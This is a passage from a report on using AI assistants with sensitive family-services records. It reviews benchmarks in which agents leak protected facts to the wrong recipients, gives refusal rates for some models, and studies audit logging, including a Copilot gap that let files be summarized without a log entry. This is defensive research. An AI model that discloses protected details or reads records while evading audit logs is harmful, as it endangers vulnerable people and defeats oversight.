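However, the second version partly tests whether the assistant questions a direct order, which is different from noticing unprompted that a fact doesn't belong. In the published example, a manager asks the assistant to write feedback to an engineer and tells it to mention a possible delay to the engineer's promotion. An assistant that mentions the delay is doing what it was told. It may still be wrong to send the message, but the manager made the mistake first. A council might want its assistant to question such an order.

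Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models conveyed more information but also leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models sometimes protect a secret only because they overlook it in a long text, and that large models defer more to the user. Setting GPT-5 to reason for longer reduced violations only slightly.

Fu and colleagues also tried two prompts on GPT-5. A general instruction to withhold sensitive information cut violations from 27.8 to 21.3 percent, but conveyance fell from 93 to 81 percent. Asking the model to consider the sender, the recipient and whether each item was appropriate resulted in violations of 22.1 percent and conveyance of 84.9 percent. The second prompt is better, but with it more than one message in five still disclosed something it shouldn't have.

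### Newer agents

The models in CI-Work are old by now. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested much newer ones in October with AgentCIScope, a benchmark of 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. They tested 12 agents, each a combination of a model and a framework, the software that gives the model its tools. A task counts as leaked if at least one protected fact reaches someone who shouldn't have it. These are eight of the 12:

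| Model | Framework | Tasks completed | Tasks leaked, first run | Tasks leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
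| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. They also reworded the requests in ways that tend to cause leaks, such as asking for exact quotations or a self-contained briefing, though they never asked for the protected facts. The rates are more useful for comparing agents. Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so a council should test the whole product it plans to buy rather than rely on a score for the model inside it.

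In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks for an email updating an engineering manager on job candidates. The email should use the source's wording where that wording affects a candidate's standing. GPT-6 Astra found a background-check note about one candidate's 2017 misdemeanor and included it in the email. The manager was entitled to know how far each candidate had got, but not to see the background check. A head teacher's request for "the full picture" could similarly lead an assistant to include restricted details in a letter about the mother's children.

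Repeating each task five times raised the share of tasks with a leak by 4 to 19 percentage points. A fact missing from one draft may appear in the next, so a worker who keeps asking for new drafts gives the assistant more chances to include it. A test that runs each task once will miss some leaks. For Opus 5 in Claude Code, about three in ten of the tasks with at least one leak had none on the first run.

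But the leaks tended to cluster in certain tasks. If every task had carried the same 32.5 percent risk on every run, five runs would have exposed a leak in 86 percent of tasks. The actual figure was 46 percent, so many tasks leaked repeatedly or not at all. A council can therefore find much of the problem by testing many different kinds of letter a few times each.

### Card numbers and ordinary details

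On average, agents leaked 17 percent of credit-card details and 29 percent of Social Security numbers, but 77 percent of booking details and 85 percent of personal preferences. Guo and colleagues conclude that agents better protect information that people conventionally recognize as sensitive.

A likely reason is that a card number is recognizable in any document and almost never belongs in an email to a colleague, so a model can protect it with a simple rule. A hotel booking or a child's choir practice becomes sensitive only because of who is reading and what has happened to the family. The mother's address is closer to these details, since most families' addresses routinely appear in letters.

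Some of the gap may come from the labels, though. A human annotator who checked a sample thought it was fine to give hotel staff some of a guest's preferences, because they could then offer better service. If the benchmark counts harmless sharing like this as leakage, the figure for preferences is too high. This objection is much weaker for booking details, because a violent partner can use them to learn where someone will be on a particular night.

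### Usefulness and restraint

Fu and colleagues' results suggest a trade-off in which assistants that tell recipients more of what they need also tell them more of what they shouldn't know. The correlation between conveyance and violations was 0.39, so conveyance accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in violations. They say the trade-off is "not a fixed frontier", because some models conveyed a lot in some directions while leaking little.

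The newer results also make a fixed trade-off between completing tasks and avoiding leaks look unlikely. On Guo and colleagues' tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 2 percentage points more than Opus 5 in Claude Code but leaked on 62 points more. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) found a similar spread among 15 agents with access to a user's messages, calendar and other applications. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything the recipient needed in 81 percent of 117 scenarios and leaked in 14 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything needed in 97 percent but leaked in 98 percent.

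A low leakage rate can also hide refusals. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 19 percent of Goel and Gurevych's scenarios, but it refused 42 percent of them. Among those it attempted, the rate was

18.8% ÷ (1 − 0.419) = 32.4%

A council that compared only the first figures would think GPT-5.4 was nearly as careful as Opus 4.7.

Goel and Gurevych then asked three of the agents to name the recipient and state what would be appropriate for that person before writing the message. Average leakage on attempted tasks fell from 52 to 16 percent, and the share of messages with everything the recipient needed rose from 63 to 86 percent. This is the best evidence that an assistant can become both more useful and more discreet.

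A similar prompt made GPT-5 less useful in CI-Work, which is harder to explain. GPT-5 already conveyed 93 percent of the essential items, so it had little room to improve. Some of Goel and Gurevych's agents often refused or left things out, and considering the recipient may have helped them identify what they could safely say. A council can easily try the prompt, but it should check the effect on its own letters.

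Adding a separate model to censor finished messages worked badly. Leakage fell from 38 to 10 percent of scenarios, but the share of messages with everything the recipient needed dropped from 63 to 23 percent. The censoring model wasn't given the task, so it deleted essential facts along with private ones. AirGapAgent's minimizer avoids this mistake because it is given the task when it selects facts.

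The trade-off seems real when a developer just tells a model to be more cautious. It is much weaker across models, and a developer can sometimes avoid it by giving the model a better way to decide.

### Leaks that add up

A family's case may involve dozens of letters over several years. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested how disclosures accumulate when an assistant remembers a great deal about one person. They invented ten people with about 147 personal facts each and had models write to recipients such as landlords, doctors and employers. A typical message needed about 7 of the facts, while about 84 were inappropriate to share. That ratio is more realistic for a long case file than CI-Work's four of each.

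Their violation measure is the share of a person's private facts that the model ever reveals to someone who shouldn't get them. For GPT-5 it was 0.1 percent after one task and 9.6 percent after 40. With five attempts at every task, it reached 25.1 percent. If a fact has probability p of appearing wrongly in a message, its chance of appearing at least once in n independent messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

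If each letter has a 2 percent risk of disclosure, the chance of at least one disclosure in 40 letters is 55 percent. A worker who checks one letter and finds no disclosure has therefore learned little about the next 39.

The models were fairly good at choosing the right subject but worse at choosing which details to share. GPT-5 gave a university's financial aid office 82 percent of the financial facts it needed and 14 percent of those it didn't. One model told an emergency room about a withheld bonus, and another gave an employer's benefits office the case number of a divorce. For the mother, this could mean a letter that correctly explains a change of school but also names the new street.

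Stricter prompts made GPT-5 reveal fewer private facts, but also fewer necessary ones. Adding private facts to its memory led to more violations without improving the messages. These results support filtering records by task as well as by permission. If a letter concerns two weeks' absence, the software can fetch only the notes from those weeks.

Conversations give an assistant more chances to reveal something, but longer ones don't always lead to much more leakage. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, October 2026) turned CIMemories into 4,410 dialogues between two AI agents. One agent represents a person and contacts the other, which might play a psychiatrist or a landlord. Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, leaked about 1.6 percent of inappropriate facts in one-turn dialogues and 4.9 percent in six-turn dialogues, while the rate for a related model with 8 billion weights hardly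 changed. In the six-turn dialogues, most models leaked fastest in the first turn or two.

Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that capability and leakage go together is too broad for their evidence. None of their seven models shared most of what was needed while leaking little, but all seven were open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, and the agents in the newer benchmarks don't fit the pattern. A prompt based on contextual integrity also cut the 4B reasoning model's leakage by about 2 percentage points, while average completeness across the models stayed nearly the same.

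Studies also differ on whether reasoning reduces leaks. Sharma and colleagues found that reasoning versions of Qwen models leaked slightly more than ordinary ones, but Mireshghallah and colleagues found that reasoning reduced violations in a larger Qwen model. Fu and colleagues found little effect. A council shouldn't assume that a reasoning model will leak less.

### Planning a message before sending it

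PrivacyFlow, a method from Staab and colleagues, plans each message around what its recipient could deduce. It is the most thoroughly tested defense for this problem. Its October 2026 tests used 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. A sequence fails if it contains even one leak. Utility measures how well the assistant did the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

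| Model | Sequences without a leak | With PrivacyFlow | Utility | With PrivacyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 0.89 | 0.78 |

PrivacyFlow's planning reduced the number of individual tasks with a leak by 53 to 80 percent. A simple instruction to protect privacy, tested on three of the models, had much less effect. It changed the share of leak-free tasks by at most about 3 percentage points, and lowered it for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

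With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow fixed 382 leaks and introduced 57. It also caused 240 new failures to do the task properly. Only 26 of these came with a fixed leak, so withholding secrets was not the main cause of the lost utility. Most of the rest were messages that left out an important detail or got one wrong, in tasks where there had been no leak to fix. Better planning might therefore recover much of the lost utility without giving up the privacy.

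With PrivacyFlow, Gemini 3.8 Flash still leaked in 5 percent of tasks. At that rate, 20 letters about a family would have a 64 percent chance of containing at least one leak, if the letters were independent. The researchers deliberately made the tasks hard, so ordinary letters should leak less often, but nobody has measured how much less. In half of a sample of the remaining failures, the plan included more detail than the recipient needed, such as a full street address for someone who only had to confirm a postcode.

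The software also lets the writing model depart from the planning model's list of facts the message may contain. Staab and colleagues chose this so that the assistant could adapt to unexpected events. For a letter about a protected family, a council would be wiser to give the writing model only the facts on the list, even if more letters go unfinished.

PrivacyFlow takes nearly four times as long and uses about three times as much text. It can also leave much of the work to the user. GPT-5.4 asked for confirmation in 89 percent of tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in 3 percent. Another model played the user in these tests and accepted nearly every proposal, so the results don't show whether a tired social worker would catch a bad one.

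### How far to trust the scores

All these benchmarks from CI-Work onward use invented people and records, which makes the research possible, since nobody should publish a real family's file. But invented documents are tidier than real ones. A real file may contain two versions of an address, a note under the wrong child's name, a decade of abbreviations, and a promise that a worker made to the mother by phone and recorded in half a sentence. An assistant that does well on clean text could miss that promise.

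Language models also do most of the scoring. They seem reliable at detecting whether a message contains a particular fact. In *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark of conversations among several people, a model's judgments matched a human's in at least 94 percent of 103 samples. The judge in CI-Work disagreed with the majority of human annotators in 43 cases, and in 38 of those it missed a sensitive item that the annotators noticed. CIMemories' judge counted only facts that the message stated in full, so a hint about where someone lived would not have counted as a leak. True leakage on CI-Work and CIMemories is therefore probably somewhat higher than reported.

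People find it harder to agree on whether a fact should have been in the message at all. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, had 599 people compare pairs of messages that AI agents had written. Two annotators agreed 78 percent of the time about whether a message leaked something sensitive, and 76 percent of the time about whether it omitted something relevant. These figures look similar, but agreement by chance was much more likely for omissions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

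kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators marked only 16.5 percent of messages as omitting something. If they had done so at random at that rate, they would have agreed

0.165² + 0.835² = 72.4%

of the time. Kappa for omissions is therefore only about 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For leaks it was 0.56, which is moderate. The annotators hadn't seen the records behind the messages, so they had little to go on when judging what was missing. Practitioners who know a case should do better, but a benchmark's usefulness scores may deserve even less trust than its privacy scores.

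Some benchmarks avoid disagreement by leaving out the hard cases. Mireshghallah and colleagues had a model label each fact from three points of view (very protective of privacy, pragmatic and unconcerned) and used only the facts on which all three agreed. Guo and colleagues used a similar rule to decide which protected facts to keep. The leaks they report should therefore be fairly clear mistakes, but the scores give little evidence of how assistants handle cases that would divide a family-services team.

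An average opinion can also be wrong for a particular person. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) compared 13 models with 677 people and found that a general sense of privacy can differ greatly from an individual's. Tamber and colleagues trained small models on their annotators' judgments, and the models then followed common expectations better. But a council would still have to record the mother's own conditions and give them to the assistant.

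### A test on real case files

A council could settle much of this with letters its staff have already sent. With legal approval, researchers working inside the council's systems would choose closed cases and restore each file to its state on the day before a letter went out. The assistant would get the worker's original request and write its own version of the letter.

Two experienced practitioners would mark which facts the recipient needed and which they shouldn't have received, using any conditions the family had set. They would put disputed facts in a separate group with its own score. Other practitioners would then compare the assistant's letters with the originals without knowing who wrote which. Existing benchmarks lack this comparison, which matters because social workers also include information in letters that they shouldn't. An assistant with a 3 percent violation rate would be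 an improvement if the staff rate were 6 percent, but a danger if it were 1 percent.

The test should cover many kinds of letter, with several drafts of each, and include some requests that push for more detail. It should also compare an ordinary assistant with one that names the recipient first and one that plans as PrivacyFlow does. Researchers would need roughly 1,100 letters from each source to distinguish a 4 percent violation rate from a 2 percent rate with reasonable confidence. A single council might not have enough suitable letters, but several could run the same test and combine their counts without sharing any records.

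If the assistant disclosed no more than staff and left out no more of what recipients needed, the council could let it draft routine letters from the file. If it disclosed more, staff should choose the passages it may use. Even if it did very well on average, the council shouldn't rely on it to protect the mother's address, because a test of 1,100 letters could easily miss an error that happens once in 5,000. The council should keep the program that searches every outgoing letter for the street name.

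## Can review after the fact work when software does the reading?

Filters, trained models and careful drafting all let some mistakes through, so hospitals and councils also check afterward who read what. Emergency overrides depend heavily on this check. Hospital logs are hard to review even when only people read the records, and an assistant can read hundreds of notes to answer one question.

### When overrides become routine

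Rostad and Edsberg found that overrides at a Norwegian hospital were too common to count as exceptions. They also concluded that auditing the overrides for misuse wasn't feasible, because the log was huge and staff had often picked a reason from a preset list or typed something uninformative. The few informative reasons were still useful for showing which everyday needs the ordinary access rules had missed.

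Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) report in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* that staff in this study used overrides to open about half of 100,000 patients' records, and that about 45 percent of users did so. These figures are second-hand, and the wording leaves it unclear whether the 12,298 staff mentioned were all the users or only those who used an override. Even if the true share of records were a fifth of the reported share, reviewers would have had about 10,000 patients' records to ask about.

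A Norwegian simulation, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, found that a complete audit would be unfeasible at a large hospital and that checking even a few percent of the log entries would be a very large job. Yet Norway's code requires hospitals to follow up every override.

The override for genetic reports at the hospital in Porto covered far fewer records. Only 11 doctors could open these reports directly. When anyone else tried, the software logged the time, session, report, whether the person went ahead and the reason given. Superiors were notified in weekly summaries. Farinha and colleagues counted 208 overrides in the first 15 weeks, or about 14 a week, which managers could reasonably review.

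A longer study of the same system, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, ran to the end of 2012. Users outside the authorized group made 5,608 attempts, went ahead in 55 percent of them and turned back in the rest. They gave these reasons for the 3,071 overrides:

| Reason | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Urgent", from the preset list | 40% |
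| "I belong or should belong to the authorized group", from the preset list | 27% |
| The user's own words | 33% |

In about half of the typed reasons, users said that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. Together with reasons from users who said they belonged in the authorized group, these accompanied nearly half of all overrides and suggest that the list of permitted readers was too short. *Experience-based access management* proposes using logs to correct mismatches between the access people should have and the access the software gives them. The Porto hospital could have let doctors open results they had ordered, if Portuguese law allowed it. Managers would then have had fewer overrides to review, and each would have been more likely to matter.

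The reasons were much less useful for judging a particular access. Each of the three heaviest users repeated almost the same reason for nearly four years. One chose "urgent" 134 times, and another typed 124 times that they had requested the exam. A reviewer can't tell from these entries which cases were really urgent. Six reasons were blank, even though the software was supposed to require one.

The turn-backs are also hard to interpret. The heaviest users of the override often turned back too, so some people may have closed the warning and tried again. The warning may have prevented far fewer accesses than the 45 percent suggests. In the first 15 weeks, people pressed the "no" button in 156 of the 177 turn-backs. Over the whole period, they pressed it in only 171 and closed the browser in 2,366. Either doctors almost stopped using the button after the first summer, or the two studies counted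 turn-backs differently.

Ferreira and colleagues also asked whether the hospital was following up on the reasons, and if so how, when and by whom. After more than three years of overrides, the researchers couldn't say whether anyone was reviewing them.

### Finding the reason in other records

Software can do part of the review by looking for evidence of why someone opened a record. Hospitals already store much of this evidence, and Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) used it in *Explanation-Based Auditing*. If Dr. Dave opens Alice's record and the appointments table shows she had an appointment with him, the software can explain the access without anyone asking him.

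They define an explanation as a path through the database from the patient back to the person who opened the record. The simplest kind looks like this:

opened(user, patient) ∧ appointment(patient, user) → explained

A nurse who works with Dr. Dave may have no appointment in her own name, so a longer path goes through him:

opened(user, patient) ∧ appointment(patient, doctor) ∧ same group(doctor, user) → explained

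The software works out the groups from the log. If n people opened a patient's record, that patient adds 1/n² to the strength of the tie between any two of them. A record that only two people opened adds 1/4, while one that 100 people opened adds 1/10,000. A clustering program then puts people with strong ties in the same group. It correctly placed medical students on a psychiatric rotation with the psychiatric staff, although they had the same department code as all other medical students.

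Fabbri and LeFevre tested this on a week's log from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to 124,000 patients' records. Simple explanations without groups covered 90 percent of accesses. With groups, the software's explanations covered over 94 percent of accesses on the test day.

Much of this success came from counting an earlier access by the same person as an explanation. When someone opened a patient's record for the first time that week, appointments, visits and documents written by that person explained only 11 percent of accesses. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology records, along with the groups, raised this to about 73 percent. The accesses left unexplained were often by staff who help many departments, such as nurses who insert intravenous lines. The researchers had only a few weeks of related data, so a hospital with complete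 records might be able to explain more.

The researchers also checked whether the software would explain accesses without a real reason. They created a fake log by pairing users and patients at random, and over 90 percent of the accesses that the broader groups explained were real. But this is an easy test, because a random employee and patient seldom have any connection, while real snoops look up people they know. In the invented case, the partner's cousin works on the same team as the mother's social workers, so the group rule would explain the cousin's access. For a restricted file, a council should accept only explanations that link the person directly to the family, such as an allocation, a recorded visit or an open emergency call.

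Even a 94 percent success rate leaves 270,000 of 4.5 million weekly accesses to review. Fabbri and Lefevre (2013), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, added patients' diagnoses as another source of reasons. By 2017 the work had become a company, Maize Analytics, which advertised that it could filter out 95 to 99 percent of accesses, according to Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017). If that sales claim held at Michigan, filtering out 99 percent would leave 45,000 accesses a week, or perhaps 5,000 distinct pairs of employee and patient, since each pair accounted for about nine accesses. A privacy office could then review the pairs in order of how suspicious they look.

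### Warning the people who were caught

The strongest evidence that review changes behavior is *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022). From January to July 2018, a monitoring system at a large academic medical center flagged 444 employees who had opened records without permission and weren't part of the patient's care team. The center emailed 219 of them, chosen at random, on the night of the access to tell them that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorized access violates privacy. The other 225 got no email until the trial ended, when the center disciplined all the offenders.

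| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |

The center later confirmed that every access was a real breach. This is a large effect for one email, though the trial covered only one center and ended within seven months. The journal labels the trial nonrandomized, but the text describes random selection. One author worked at Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. These problems are reasons to repeat the trial, but they are unlikely to explain the difference between 2 and 40 percent.

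The trial measured only accesses that the monitoring system could detect, so a warned employee who asked a colleague to look instead would have counted as a success. Everyone in the trial had already read at least one record, so the emails prevented further looks but came too late to stop the first, which is all the cousin needs.

The repeat accesses also show a weakness in explanation-based auditing. Of the 326 repeats by employees who weren't warned, 313 involved the same patient as before. A program that accepts an earlier access as an explanation would have approved all 313. The program should accept an earlier access only if it can explain that access independently.

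### What an assistant's log must hold

An ordinary log entry is informative because a person who opens a note has probably read at least some of it. Suppose one of the mother's allocated workers asks an AI assistant whether the mother has missed any appointments since March. The software searches 300 notes, puts passages from 40 into the context window and displays three sentences based on four notes, so no single count of notes shows what the worker read.

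If the log lists only the notes retrieved, a reviewer may not spot the one a snoop was looking for among hundreds of others. Listing only the notes cited in the answer can miss a serious fault, such as the mother's address entering the context window without appearing in the first answer. The council would want to know about that before the assistant revealed the address in reply to a follow-up question.

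A useful log therefore keeps several facts about each question:

| The log records | A reviewer can find out |
|---|---|
| The person who asked, as well as the software's login | Whom to question |
| The question | What the person wanted to know |
| The notes retrieved and those given to the model | Whether the permission check worked |
| The notes used in the answer | Which information probably reached the person |
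| The answer shown | What the person could actually read |

Which notes were used is the hardest thing to record, because software can only estimate which passages affected an answer. A model's own list of sources may be incomplete. The log should therefore label this entry as an estimate, and the entry should never replace the full list.

Records also change after someone reads them. *Analysis of the quality of hospital information systems audit trails*, a study of Portuguese hospitals, argues that the best way to settle accountability in a lawsuit is to restore the records to their state at the time of care. An assistant's log would likewise need to record which version of each note the assistant read. Otherwise, a worker could be blamed for reading an address that somebody added a week later.

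A log this complete is itself a sensitive record, because if an answer contains the mother's address, so does the log. The council should store the full answers separately, with their own short list of readers, and leave only identifiers in the main log.

Microsoft makes a similar separation. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that the standard audit log holds only metadata about Copilot use. It leaves out the text of questions and answers to protect privacy, though investigators can collect that text with another Microsoft tool. This design is reasonable, but a reviewer who sees only the standard log would know that the cousin had used Copilot without knowing that the cousin had asked where the mother lives.

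The person a record describes may be a better reviewer than any official. Norwegians can already see which hospital employees have opened their records, through the *Patient records* page on Helsenorge, the national health portal. The mother would immediately recognize the cousin's name, which an auditor would see as just another team member's. But this works only if the list names the person who asked, not just the assistant's service account.

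She would also need to know why each person looked at her file. Fabbri and LeFevre point out that patients may recognize their doctor's name but seldom that of the radiologist who read their x-ray. With an assistant, the list could also fill up with people whose searches only scanned her notes. A council could show her the people who received answers that drew on her file, with a short reason for each, and keep the longer list for its own reviewers.

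### The gap in Copilot's log

In early July 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of a software startup, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarize a file without leaving a proper record. Pistachio's *Copilot broke your audit log* explains that a request for a summary normally produces a log entry showing that Copilot opened the file on the user's behalf. But heise online's *AI assistant* reports that if the user asked for a summary with no link to the file, the entry was empty.

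This required no technical skill. An employee could have done it by accident because they didn't want a link in the answer. Pistachio gives the example of someone about to join a competitor, who could have done it on purpose to read the company's files unnoticed.

Microsoft rated the problem "important" and fixed it on August 17, 2025, but reportedly decided not to notify customers, according to AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*. Heise online reports that the company had known about the problem for months. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that Copilot's audit entries now include details of the SharePoint files it refers to.

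The fix corrected only later log entries, so customers needed to know that earlier ones might be incomplete. If a council had investigated a leak that summer, it could have cleared the person responsible because the log showed no access to the file. Korman was right to object to Microsoft's silence, even if nobody ever exploited the gap.

The software may have built its log from the sources cited in the answer, since leaving out the link also left the file out of the log. A safer program would write the entry when it opens the file, before the model produces any text, so that nothing the user asks for could affect the entry. The council could also compare the assistant's log with the case system's log each night. Any file that appears in only one would point to a fault.

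Administrators' actions need logging too. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log some changes to agents' sharing, authentication, logging and publication from at least August 29 to September 25, 2025. An administrator could therefore have shared an agent more widely without leaving the expected record. Microsoft restored the missing entries by October 5, but logging for two of the four kinds of event later became unreliable again and still was in March 2026. Testing the log once, when a council buys an assistant, is therefore not enough. If the council already asks for dummy records each morning to test its labels, it could also check that each request appears in the log, including requests for an answer without a link.

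### More entries, but more information

Assistants would make the old method of review unworkable. Suppose 100 workers each open 40 notes a day by hand, which produces 4,000 log entries. If each worker instead asks an assistant 20 questions a day and each question retrieves 300 notes, the log gains 600,000 entries a day, 150 times as many.

Broad searches would also make programs that look for unusual behavior less reliable. Yeng and colleagues tested such programs on a year of simulated logs from a hospital with 53 employees, using facts such as how many patients' records each person opened in a day. The programs with the best detection rate found 88 percent of the person-days with malicious access. But the simulated attackers had stolen someone's login and typically opened more records than ordinary staff, whereas a cousin who reads one file wouldn't stand out. The programs were also much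 worse at telling ordinary days from abnormal ones, most of which involved legitimate emergency overrides. Even with the most precise method, about one alarm in three was false.

These objections are weaker if reviewers look at questions instead of notes. The 100 workers ask only 2,000 questions a day, half the number of entries in the old log. A question is also more informative than a log entry. If someone with no connection to the case asks "Where is she living now?", that is much more suspicious than an entry showing that the same person opened a file.

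Software can also attach a reason to every access without asking a busy worker to type one. In *Flexible Access Control for Dynamic Collaborative Environments*, Dekker proposed a system in which people get access first and later justify it in a form that a computer can check. For an assistant, an ordinary program could record that the worker was allocated to this family when the question arrived, or had an open emergency call about it. The reviewer could check either fact against the case system.

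As with overrides, the language model shouldn't supply the reason for an access. It could write a plausible explanation for any access, and thousands of these would be even less useful to a reviewer than Porto's thousand claims of urgency. A program can record that someone was allocated to the case, but not why that person wanted the address. If an allocated worker passed the address to the partner, the log would still show a valid justification.

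Reviewing a random sample of all questions would be a poor way to protect one family. If a snoop asks one improper question, a reviewer who reads 40 of the 2,000 daily questions has a 2 percent chance of seeing it. If the snoop asks ten, the chance of seeing at least one is still only 18 percent.

The council should therefore review some questions much more closely than others. If 1 percent of questions involve restricted families, one person could check all 20 a day. The software could list first the questions from people with no recorded link to the family, and email those people the same night, as the medical center did. Checking a small random sample of the other questions would still be worthwhile, because it could reveal misuse by people whose access always looks justified.

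A language model could help review logs by grouping similar questions or finding a series of small ones that together narrow down where someone lives. There is no good evidence yet on how well this works with real logs. The reviewing model would also read the most sensitive questions in the organization, so it would need the same filters and logging as the assistant it checks.

### Staging improper questions

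A hospital or council could measure this by adding a few invented families to its live system and asking trusted staff to snoop on them. The reviewers would know that a test would take place sometime that year, but not when, who was taking part or which families were invented. Some testers should work on the same team as the family's social worker and have a personal connection that appears only in a staff declaration. Others should spread their questions over several weeks or ask the assistant to leave out its sources.

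One group of reviewers would get an ordinary log of people, files and times, and another would get the fuller log, with questions, answers and automatic reasons. The researchers would compare how many staged questions each group caught, how long it took to catch them, how many hours of work the review required and how many innocent employees the reviewers suspected. If reviewers caught 90 of 100 staged questions, the true rate would probably be between 83 and 94 percent. That range is precise enough to decide how freely staff should be able to override ordinary restrictions.

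Repeating the email trial with assistants would also be worthwhile, because asking a question may feel less like snooping than opening a file. If so, more people may snoop, but a warning soon afterward could also surprise them more and work even better.

Any organization with an override could provide useful evidence at almost no cost by publishing the share of its overrides for which a named reviewer recorded a decision, and how many days those decisions took.
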